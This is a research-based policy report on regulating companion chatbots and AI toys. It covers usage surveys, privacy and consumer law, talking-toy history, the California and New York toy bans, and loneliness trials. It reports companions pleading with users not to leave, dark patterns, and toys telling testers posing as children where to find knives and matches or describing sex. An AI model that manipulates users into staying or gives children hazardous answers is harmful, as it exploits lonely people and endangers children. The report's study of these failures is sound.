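# Regulating companion AI products marketed to children and lonely adults

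## What companion products are and how law can reach them

A companion AI product is a chatbot, app, toy or robot that maintains an ongoing, personal relationship with its user. Users treat it as a friend, a romantic partner or someone to confide in, and they return to the same character day after day. Most of these products are recent. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. American states began to pass statutes specifically about companion chatbots in 2025, mainly to protect children and lonely adults.

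*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship to a person, whatever its designer intended. A definition based on use suits researchers but works less well in law, because a company has to know before launch whether a law applies to its product. Statutes therefore use their own definitions. The conversational core of all these products is a companion chatbot, an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The operator is the company that makes the product available to users and carries the legal duties.

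### How a companion works and earns money

Current companions run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce the next words of a conversation. The model has no fixed character of its own, so the operator gives it one by placing written instructions before each conversation that specify a name, age, manner of speaking and past. Many apps let users edit these details. Rauh and colleagues examined five of the most popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025 and found controls for a character's appearance, gender, age, background story and thoughts. Paradot gave its characters jobs and home cities, like profiles on a dating app.

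The model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so to give a character memory, the app saves notes or extracts from earlier chats and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives. This is called persistent conversational memory, and it is separate from the company's storage of the conversations. An operator can keep years of chat logs that the character never uses, or turn off the character's recall without deleting any logs. Operators also sell memory. When a researcher using Paradot clicked to see the character's new memories, the app showed a pitch for a paid upgrade instead.

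Companion apps also send messages to draw users back. Some of the five apps had notifications on by default, and Linky and Paradot offered in-app currency to users who enabled them. Other messages expressed worry after the user had been away. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seemed to the researchers to prime users to disclose more about themselves.

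All five apps sold subscriptions and an in-app currency. HiWaifu also played an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. Advertising and currency bring in more money with each session. Under a flat subscription, each extra message only adds to the operator's computing costs, and the profit comes from users who never cancel. A subscription business therefore has less reason to maximise time spent in the app and more reason to cultivate attachment, which is a problem for any rule that only measures time. When the researchers wrote that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!", while Linky's and Replika's asked for an explanation.

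Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns, designs that steer the user's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense. Many of the researchers' disagreements were about degree, such as when a huge "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X", or a reward for inviting friends, stops being marketing and becomes manipulation. Legislators have to draw the same line. The study covers only a new user's first days, on accounts that listed the user as male, and the researchers do not treat single replies as a systematic test of the models.

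### Apps, general chatbots and toys

Companion apps such as Replika and Nomi advertise the relationship itself. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are tools for many purposes, but some people use them for company. Other companion products are toys and robots that talk. Knox and colleagues mention Curio, a company whose stuffed animals use a language model to talk to children as young as three.

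The differences matter legally because the operator of each kind of product knows different things about its users and makes them different promises. A company that sells a "virtual wife" can hardly deny that it expects users to become attached, while a general chatbot's operator can deny it with some justification. A toymaker knows that its users are children, but a three-year-old cannot read a warning, and the parent who bought the toy may be in another room. The categories also overlap. Knox and colleagues describe a flirtatious, sexually explicit character that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, released inside its general-purpose app when the iPhone version reportedly carried an age rating of 12.

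General chatbots probably account for most companion use. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 83% of the American adults it classed as AI companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and 8% had used Character.AI, the best-known platform for role-play with invented characters. The poll's definition of a companion user was broad, which exaggerates the gap, but a law that covered only dedicated apps would still miss many of the conversations that prompted it.

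### How many people use them, and for what

Estimates run from 4% to 72%, and much of the spread comes from the questions.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support, based on a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026. A chart from the same survey puts companionship at 4% (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, twice the share for all adults (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

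Three months later, Elon University put the figure at 27% of adult internet users. It counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, the first of which was amusement. Two-thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves. Smaller shares had sought advice on personal matters (38%), discussed their feelings (32%), turned to AI when lonely (20%) or used it for romantic chat (9%). Those who turned to AI when lonely make up about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. The two polls therefore seem to have found similar shares of people using AI for company, and to differ in what else they counted as companion use. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the Elon poll, found that companion use was most common among people aged 30 to 49 (38%) and least common among those 65 and older (14%).

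Surveys of teenagers diverge further. The best-known number comes from the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, whose announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called such use mainstream. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers use AI for companionship, but that figure counts everyone who had tried a companion at least once. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. Slides by the study's co-author Michael Robb show that respondents also read a note excluding homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. According to Rauh and colleagues, 33% had used a companion for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or role-play.

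Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower question and found a much lower share, with 12% of teenagers saying they had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Pew reached these teenagers through their parents, 58% of whom objected to that kind of use, so the true share may be somewhat higher. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media instead asked about discussing "feelings or personal problems" with AI of any kind. Among children who use AI, 37% had done so, and 13% did so at least weekly. Among those aged 9 to 12, 29% had done so.

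The newest and largest survey, by the polling company Gallup, covers 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, and that young people in most countries tended to rate that companionship as middling.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever used an "AI companion", general chatbots included | 72% |
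| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice; for casual conversation | 12%; 16% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | How often they use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all |
| Gallup, reported by Gault | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, published November 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
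| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice; for companionship | 10%; 4% |
| Elon University | 4,031 US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven uses in six months, from amusement to romantic chat | 27% |

None of these surveys reached children under nine, the natural customers for talking toys.

### Four legal routes

Privacy law regulates how companion products handle what users tell them. The main American privacy statute for children is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, known together with the Federal Trade Commission's rule under it as COPPA. An online service that is directed at children under 13, or that actually knows a user is under 13, must generally obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects the child's personal information. The method of consent must be reasonably likely to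 show that the person consenting is the child's parent. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers users of every age. These laws can require an operator to delete a child's conversations, but they barely regulate the character's replies. For example, once a parent has validly consented, COPPA does not prohibit a companion from begging the child to keep chatting.

Toys and other physical goods also fall under product safety law, which governs what a company may sell. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces a mandatory toy standard and can seek recalls. In the EU, a manufacturer must assess a toy's hazards before putting it on the market. The advantage of product safety law is that it can act before any child is harmed. But toy standards were developed for hazards such as choking, burns, sharp edges and toxic paint, and a stuffed animal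 that passes all of those tests may still tell a four-year-old how to do something dangerous. Product safety law also mostly doesn't cover apps that have no physical body.

For adults, the most useful route is probably consumer protection law, which has no age limit. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar statutes. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Much of what Rauh and colleagues recorded looks like ordinary deception, including obscure prices, claims of "infinite" memory and unclear ways to cancel. A character's plea not to leave is a harder case because it doesn't misstate the price or the features. A regulator may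 have to argue that the plea is unfair and prove the injury.

Liability law applies after someone has been harmed. The user or the family sues for compensation, usually claiming that the operator was careless, the design was defective or the company failed to warn. Operators can respond that a chatbot's words are speech and not subject to product liability. The family must also prove causation. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, which is helpful here, a person is harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The comparison with a better design closely resembles a test that many American courts use in defective product cases, where the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

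A design obligation is a legal duty about how a product is built or behaves. It applies whether or not anyone has been harmed, whereas a successful injury suit requires the defendant to pay after the harm has occurred. The newer state laws on companion chatbots impose design obligations but enforce them through older methods, either suits by the government or a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under the statute too.

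### Two grades of evidence

Design obligations, such as checking ages, showing a notice, interrupting long sessions and referring suicidal users to a helpline, tend to sound sensible whether or not they work. Evidence on whether they work falls into two grades, direct and indirect. Direct evidence comes from testing the measure itself on companion or chatbot users, for example in an experiment that reminds only some users that they are talking to a machine. Indirect evidence comes from other products, other users or a related measure, such as a study of time limits in video games. The grade reflects how closely a study matches the measure, product and users in question, not how good the study is, so a careful experiment on gamers may deserve more trust than a sloppy one on chatbot users.

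The surveys of use belong to neither grade because they do not test any measure. They also cannot establish causation. Gallup's researchers found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but cautioned that they could not tell whether the loneliness came first.

A legal duty can change what a companion product shows users without changing anything in their lives. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support, but the figure doesn't show how many then sought help. Even an ineffective duty burdens users. An age check may collect documents or face scans from every user, including adults, and a forced break takes away whatever comfort the conversation was giving.

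Some duties could also harm users, such as a requirement that companions expire. This would address a concern raised by Knox and colleagues, who list the absence of natural endings among the traits that might hurt users and describe Replika users who felt guilty at the thought of abandoning a character. But when Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized virtual pets of the 1990s, died of neglect, the children who had looked after them were upset. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and moved away, which Knox and colleagues suggest as a gentler model. The evidence is indirect, since a Tamagotchi could not hold a conversation, and Knox and colleagues offer their own causal claims as hypotheses for others to test. Still, it gives a legislature reason to find out how users react when a companion expires before requiring it.

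## Talking toys, from Furby to the bans on AI toys

### Furby

Tiger Electronics released Furby, a furry robot with large eyes and a beak, in the autumn of 1998, about a year after the Tamagotchi reached American shops. A new Furby spoke only Furbish, a made-up language, and was programmed to use more English over weeks of play. The English phrases were already in its memory when it left the factory, but many owners concluded that it was learning from them. Furby had a microphone and reacted to loud noises, but it could not record speech or tell one word from another.

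The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, banned Furbies from its offices anyway. 404 Media reported on more than 60 pages of internal papers that the agency released in 2024 after a freedom of information request. In one mailing-list thread, staff argued over whether the toy was a threat and mentioned an "artificial intelligent chip onboard". The fear was that a Furby might hear classified conversation, learn from it and repeat it somewhere else. An employee leaked the ban to the Washington Post, which reported it in January 1999, and the agency tried to limit the embarrassment with a further memo.

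The NSA's rule applied only to its own buildings and did not involve a statute. Its staff had wrongly guessed from the Furby's behaviour that it stored what it heard, as later toys did. The mistake was easy to make because nothing on the outside of a Furby showed whether it stored sound.

### Hello Barbie

Mattel's Hello Barbie, which went on sale in 2015, was designed to record children. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over the home Wi-Fi to a server run by ToyTalk, the company that supplied the speech technology. Software there transcribed the recording, picked the best match from thousands of lines written by people, and sent it back for the doll to speak. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) notes that the doll could also bring up a detail from a conversation weeks earlier, so it had a simple form of memory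 across conversations long before the current apps.

A parent had to set up an account and agree to the recording before Hello Barbie would talk, but the doll then recorded anyone who held down its buckle. In December 2015 two mothers in California sued Mattel, ToyTalk and the firm that had certified the doll's privacy practices. Their complaint centered on the recording of children whose own parents had not consented. One of their daughters had talked to a Hello Barbie although her mother had never opened an account or agreed to the recording. The parent who owns the doll can't give the consent that COPPA requires for a visiting friend, and the doll could not detect that a friend was present.

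Families cannot sue under COPPA, so the mothers relied on California law, including claims of negligence and invasion of privacy. They later voluntarily dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again. No court ever ruled on the recording of playmates, and toys that record everyone in the room have since made the problem worse.

Security researchers had meanwhile taken the doll apart, and one extracted Wi-Fi network names and account identifiers from it. Others found that its phone app would join any Wi-Fi network with "Barbie" in the name, including one set up by an attacker, and that ToyTalk's server still accepted an outdated form of encryption with a known weakness. ToyTalk repaired several of these faults. Nobody reported that an intruder had used them to listen to a child. Mattel eventually withdrew the doll, which Murray and colleagues attribute to the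 public backlash over hacking and privacy.

### My Friend Cayla

Genesis Toys' My Friend Cayla was a technically cruder doll, in effect a Bluetooth headset shaped like a girl. Its microphone and speaker connected to a phone or tablet, where an app sent the child's questions over the internet to a speech recognition company and fetched answers. The publicly funded Norwegian Consumer Council published tests of Cayla in December 2016. Anyone within Bluetooth range could connect a phone to the doll without a code or physical access, then listen through its microphone or talk through its speaker. The council also objected to the terms of use, which gave the companies wide rights over the recordings, and to stock phrases in which Cayla told children it liked various Disney films. This complaint about advertising in the voice of a friend was an early objection to what a toy says, but it got much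 less attention than the open Bluetooth connection.

In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency, banned the Cayla doll under a law against spying equipment. Section 90 of the German telecommunications act then prohibited transmitters that look like everyday objects and can pick up private speech unnoticed. Because Cayla looked like an ordinary doll and could transmit a conversation from a child's bedroom, the agency did not have to show that anyone had misused a recording. It told shops to stop selling the doll and parents to destroy theirs, because possession was also an offence. The agency said it did not plan to take action against parents.

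The German law worked faster than any other legal tool tried on talking toys in those years, but it was very narrow. Cayla might well have been legal in Germany, whatever it said to the child, if it had paired securely and shown clearly when it was listening.

### VTech and CloudPets

The danger with Hello Barbie and Cayla was mostly what a stranger might do, but two other companies had actual breaches of children's data. VTech, a Hong Kong maker of children's electronics, ran an app store for its devices and a service that let children exchange messages and photos with their parents. In November 2015 an intruder copied data on about five million parents and 6.4 million children, including names, birthdays, photos and chat logs, and told a journalist about it. The Federal Trade Commission brought a COPPA case, its first over connected toys, alleging that VTech had collected children's information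 without proper notice and consent and had falsely promised to encrypt it. VTech settled in January 2018 for $650,000.

CloudPets were stuffed animals that passed voice messages between a child and distant relatives. Their maker, Spiral Toys, left a database of more than 800,000 customer accounts on the open internet without a password. The security researcher Troy Hunt reported in February 2017 that the database also showed where to find about two million voice recordings, and that intruders had already copied it and demanded a ransom. In 2018 Amazon, Walmart and Target stopped selling the toys, after the Mozilla Foundation passed on research showing that the animals' Bluetooth connection was still insecure.

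CloudPets could not hold a conversation, but they still caused harm because the company behind them stored recordings insecurely. A company that stores conversations with a much more capable toy can make the same mistake.

### Toys built on language models

Hello Barbie's writers could have read every line the doll would ever speak. Nobody can do that for a toy that runs on a language model, because the model generates a new reply each time. The toymaker can write instructions for the model, filter its inputs and outputs, and test the result.

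In 2025 Murray and colleagues, who work for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), bought four such toys to see how well those safeguards worked. Grok is a plush rocket from Curio, unrelated to the xAI chatbot of the same name. Miko 3 is a small robot on wheels with a face on a screen. Kumma is a teddy bear from FoloToy. The fourth, Robot MINI, could not keep an internet connection long enough to be worth testing.

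Kumma cost $99 and contained a removable unit with a battery, microphone, speaker and wireless hotspot. To talk to it, a child held down a button in its paw. The bear then used a language model to answer, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the owner could choose another on a website. Murray and colleagues consider push-to-talk the safest way for a toy to listen, because the user controls when it records. Grok, by contrast, recorded everything in its vicinity whenever it was on, and several times surprised the researchers by joining their conversation. In this one respect Kumma was the most private of the three. (It was careless in others: it never asked for a parent's consent, and the researchers could find no privacy terms for it.)

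Kumma also did worst of the three in conversation. On its default model, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. On a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. When the researchers asked about sex or drugs early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information and change the subject. Over conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it became less restrained, eventually describing sexual practices in detail and bringing up themes the researchers had not mentioned.

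OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations. A toy that succeeds in keeping a child talking therefore also makes its safeguards more likely to fail. Miko 3 mostly avoided this problem because, in its ordinary mode, it kept nothing from one question to the next. Researchers could not steer it gradually, but it still told a user presented as a five-year-old where to look for matches.

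The researchers were adults who set out to find failures, and they concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys' answers also varied from one occasion to another. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say, but not how often children heard it. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that in a January 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, but any such figure depends heavily on what the testers ask.

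FoloToy quickly suspended sales of Kumma and its other AI toys, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models because FoloToy had broken OpenAI's rules on minors. Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market* reports that the bear was soon on sale again after what FoloToy called "a full week of rigorous review". R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG, who co-wrote the report, thought a week was rather short. No regulator ordered any of these steps, which resulted from PIRG's report and OpenAI's terms of use.

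PIRG tested again in 2026, this time with seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But the GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to find knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first.

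Companies like these can get access to a language model with very little scrutiny. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, but it lets toy companies build on its models provided they keep minors safe. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number when PIRG signed up posing as a developer. Of the providers PIRG tried, only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether it was meant for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

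### The toy as a friend

A safer filter would deal with knives and matches, but not with a robot that tells a child how sad it will be when she leaves. Miko 3 said this to the researchers when they asked how it would feel, and its box contained a card addressed to "Dear best buddy". When one researcher said he wanted to go and play with his friends, the robot started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had designed it to do that. Grok sometimes said a cheerful goodbye and sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. Miko 3 also gave out "gems" for each day of play, a technique long used in mobile games.

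Parents had few ways to limit any of this. The researchers paid for a Miko subscription that included screen time limits and set a limit of 30 minutes a day. The robot kept working after 30 minutes because the limit applied only to part of the phone app. In a week when they used Miko 3 for more than an hour, the app reported 19 minutes of use.

Children have always loved toys that cannot love them back, and psychologists consider this healthy. The argument that AI toys are different rests on who does the imagining. A child makes up both halves of a conversation with an ordinary bear, and can make the bear grumpy or send it to bed, but an AI bear generates its own half. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told CapRadio (*Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children*, 2026) that magical thinking is normal in children of five and under, but that the way these toys respond is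 a poor model of real interaction. When a child in the tests called a toy a best friend, the toy agreed. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media advises against the toys altogether for children under five and urges "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 13.

There is very little direct observation of children to compare with these judgments. University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with one AI toy. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a three-year-old who said "I'm sad" to the toy, which misheard, cheerfully called itself a happy little bot and invited the child to pick another subject. Neither a filter for talk about knives nor a privacy policy would prevent this kind of failure. But the example comes from one short session, and nobody has followed children who have lived with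 such a toy for a year.

The older worry about recording also persists. In a poll by Common Sense Media, 83% of parents were at least moderately concerned about AI toys collecting personal information, and 80% about hacking and other security risks. These concerns have some basis. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a robotic pet called Ropet unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that was supposed to prevent it. Hello Barbie's memory and friendly scripts could have raised questions about attachment in 2015, but the lawsuit was about recordings, which existing law could already address.

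### The bans in California and New York

The first response from Washington was a December 2025 letter in which Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked six companies, including Mattel, Miko, Curio and FoloToy, what safeguards their toys had. By June 2026, a federal bill had been introduced and a Maryland bill had died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. California and New York banned the sale of AI toys for a fixed period.

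| | California (SB 867) | New York (A.11144-B) |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | Products designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16 that include a companion chatbot | Toys designed or intended for children aged 12 or under that include an "AI companion" |
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | Late February 2027 to late February 2032 |
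| Prohibited | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale, offering to retailers | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing |
| Who can sue | People injured by a violation | The attorney general, without proof of injury |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Civil penalty of up to $15,000 per day for each violation |

The final text of the California bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), sets the age limit at under 16, though some accounts, including one paragraph of a press release from the bill's own author, give it as 18. The bill specifies no start date, so it takes effect on the state's default date, the following 1 January. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) gives the same date. For damages, the bill relies on California's 2025 companion chatbot law, which is the source of the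 $1,000 figure.

Under New York's bill, the ban on AI-enabled children's toys starts on the 90th day after the bill becomes law and expires five years later, in 2032. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) describes the ban as running through 2031. New York takes its age limit from the federal definition of a children's toy, so a talking robot for 14-year-olds will be legal to sell there but illegal to sell in California.

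New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also has a gap in its enforcement. It forbids any person or company to make or sell a chatbot toy, but it lets the attorney general act only against an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. FoloToy would plainly qualify, but a shop that only stocks the bear could argue that it doesn't. That matters because shops and online marketplaces are the easiest businesses for a state to reach when the manufacturer is abroad.

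The weak point of California's law is its definition of a companion chatbot, which requires that a system be able to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions". The law exempts certain voice assistants and video game characters, and a toymaker might also try to avoid it by removing a toy's memory. In its ordinary mode, Miko 3 retained almost nothing but still told researchers that it loved being their companion. A court might decide that a robot sold as a best friend sustains a relationship even without memory, but the question is open.

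Neither law applies to toys that families already own. Germany's rule on Cayla technically made parents offenders, whereas California bans possession only when the holder intends to sell or exchange the toy. Both laws came too late for Christmas 2026. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to voluntarily stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Daily Voice reports that the coalition had found more than 50 on Amazon's American site, many advertised for children as young as three although the listings gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Both companies replied that they follow the law.

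### Whether a pause helps

Supporters of the bans point out that an independent laboratory must test every other toy for hazards such as lead before it goes on sale, but no comparable test exists for conversation. Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* presents the California ban as a way to keep AI toys off the market while the state writes standards for them. Sponsors of New York's ban said a pause would give the state time to study how the toys affect children, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). California's bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly 74 to 1.

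The strongest part of this case is the customers' age. If an AI friend does impair how a three-year-old learns to get along with people, the damage may take years to show, and by then many children will have grown up with one. Nobody has demonstrated such damage, but supporters argue that sellers should have to settle the question before they sell the toys, as sellers already do with paint. Some of the supporters' other evidence is weaker. In their argument to a California State Assembly committee, they cited the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida after an intense relationship with a chatbot, but he was using an app, and SB 867 does not cover apps.

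Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, made the fullest case against the California bill shortly before it passed. He argued that a sales ban would keep researchers from finding out what the toys do, because an afternoon in a laboratory cannot show the effect of a year of ordinary use. He predicted that researchers would know about as much in 2031 as they do now. He also argued that a ban gives companies no reason to invest in safety, because it treats them all the same however careful they are, and that children without an AI bear will still have a phone or tablet. In a national survey by Hinduja and a colleague, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience.

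The research objection is partly right. The bans in California and New York leave the toys on sale in most of the country and abroad, and a laboratory in Los Angeles can still own an AI bear and watch children play with it. A year-long study in ordinary homes would be harder. New York's ban on distribution might even apply to a researcher who handed out the toys, though the attorney general would struggle to argue that the researcher was an operator. More importantly, years of unrestricted sales had also produced hardly any research of this kind, and the companies that hold the conversation logs have little incentive to publish their contents.

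Hinduja's best example was Kumma, which its maker fixed within weeks of a consumer group exposing its problems, without any ban. PIRG's later tests support his argument on Kumma, but Alilo's bunny is evidence against it, since it received the same publicity and failed again a year later. Public testing seems to work on companies that fear embarrassment, but testers have to find the problems first, and the seven toys tested are a small sample of those on sale.

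His comparison of careful and careless companies has a different problem. He imagines a responsible toy that records every conversation, shows the parent a transcript and deletes it after 90 days. Curio's Grok does almost exactly that, but it also recorded everything said near it and sometimes answered a goodbye with "Bummer". A company can handle data carefully and still build a toy that a five-year-old finds hard to leave, so the toy would pass a standard based on transcripts and deletion without anyone examining its friendship with the child.

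Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects to the breadth of the ban because it would deny children technology that might benefit them. Some evidence supports this. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking with a chatbot improved primary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, though they add that researchers want specialised systems for such work and that today's toys run on general-purpose ones. A narrower law could have exempted toys that teach vocabulary and don't claim to be a child's best friend. California's definition may unintentionally exempt such a toy if its conversation is limited enough.

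The more serious flaw in both laws is that they expire without ordering or funding a study, or setting the conditions a toy must meet before it can go back on sale. The Cambridge researchers who watched the 14 children had asked for enforceable standards, testing with children before release, and labels showing parents what a toy records. Unless California writes rules of that kind first, the same toys will become legal again there on 1 January 2031, with the same gaps in the evidence.

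## What is known about dependence, loneliness and harm

Much of the case for regulating AI companions depends on whether they make people lonelier or emotionally dependent. Users are emotionally dependent if they find it hard to reduce their reliance on a companion and that reliance either displaces other support or causes distress when access ends. Someone who chats with a companion every evening but could easily stop is not dependent in this sense.

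The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people at random to use a chatbot or do something else. The groups start out alike on average, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the chatbot.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a claim they had heard from Replika's chief executive and her investors, that lonely people use the app and feel less lonely as a result. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching online videos or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos did. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be useless had no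 effect on loneliness.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* also reports a week-long experiment. The 2024 working paper described a consistent reduction in loneliness over the week, but the published version describes "momentary reductions" after use. The published wording is more careful, because people felt better after each chat but may have been no less lonely in general by the end of the week.

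Trials lasting several weeks have not found a general benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not at the end.

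At a follow-up four weeks later, 14 of 65 people from the Replika group had carried on using it, and six still were. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 had carried on playing, and 26 still were. Most people evidently don't become dependent on a companion after a few weeks of use. But the researchers had paid these participants to use Replika, and someone who downloads a companion because they are lonely has a stronger reason to keep using it. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was also too small to rule out modest effects. It would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average).

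In a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students, some texted a randomly chosen peer, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a peer were less lonely afterwards. The chatbot did no better than the journal. In De Freitas and colleagues' single-session study, an AI companion did as well as a person. The advantage of human contact may therefore take time to appear, perhaps because a stranger who texts back every day can become a friend.

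Very few trials have measured dependence. Guingrich and Graziano describe one by Chandra and colleagues, who encouraged 89 people to use a general chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare kinds of chatbot use but could not show how using a chatbot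 compares with not using one. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across the whole sample, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. The remaining finding is a correlation between choosing to spend more time with ChatGPT and doing worse on the trial's measures of loneliness, contact with other people, dependence and problematic use. In the 2025 version, the coefficients linking daily time to the final scores were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4) and 0.10 for dependence (on a scale of 1 to 5). Guingrich and Graziano consider effects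 of this size small.

The trial also included few people who resembled the most devoted users of companion apps. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, participants' average dependence score was 1.45, near the bottom of the scale.

### A trial that took chatbots away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual method by having people stop using AI. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and paid about half of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks, while the others gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked for ChatGPT use on other devices.

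Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This is a small change, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. People in this group also met others in person more often. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

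The result is surprising because these people hardly used ChatGPT for company. About 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A chatbot may therefore reduce human contact even when people don't use it as a companion. If so, laws that apply only to companion chatbots would miss part of the problem.

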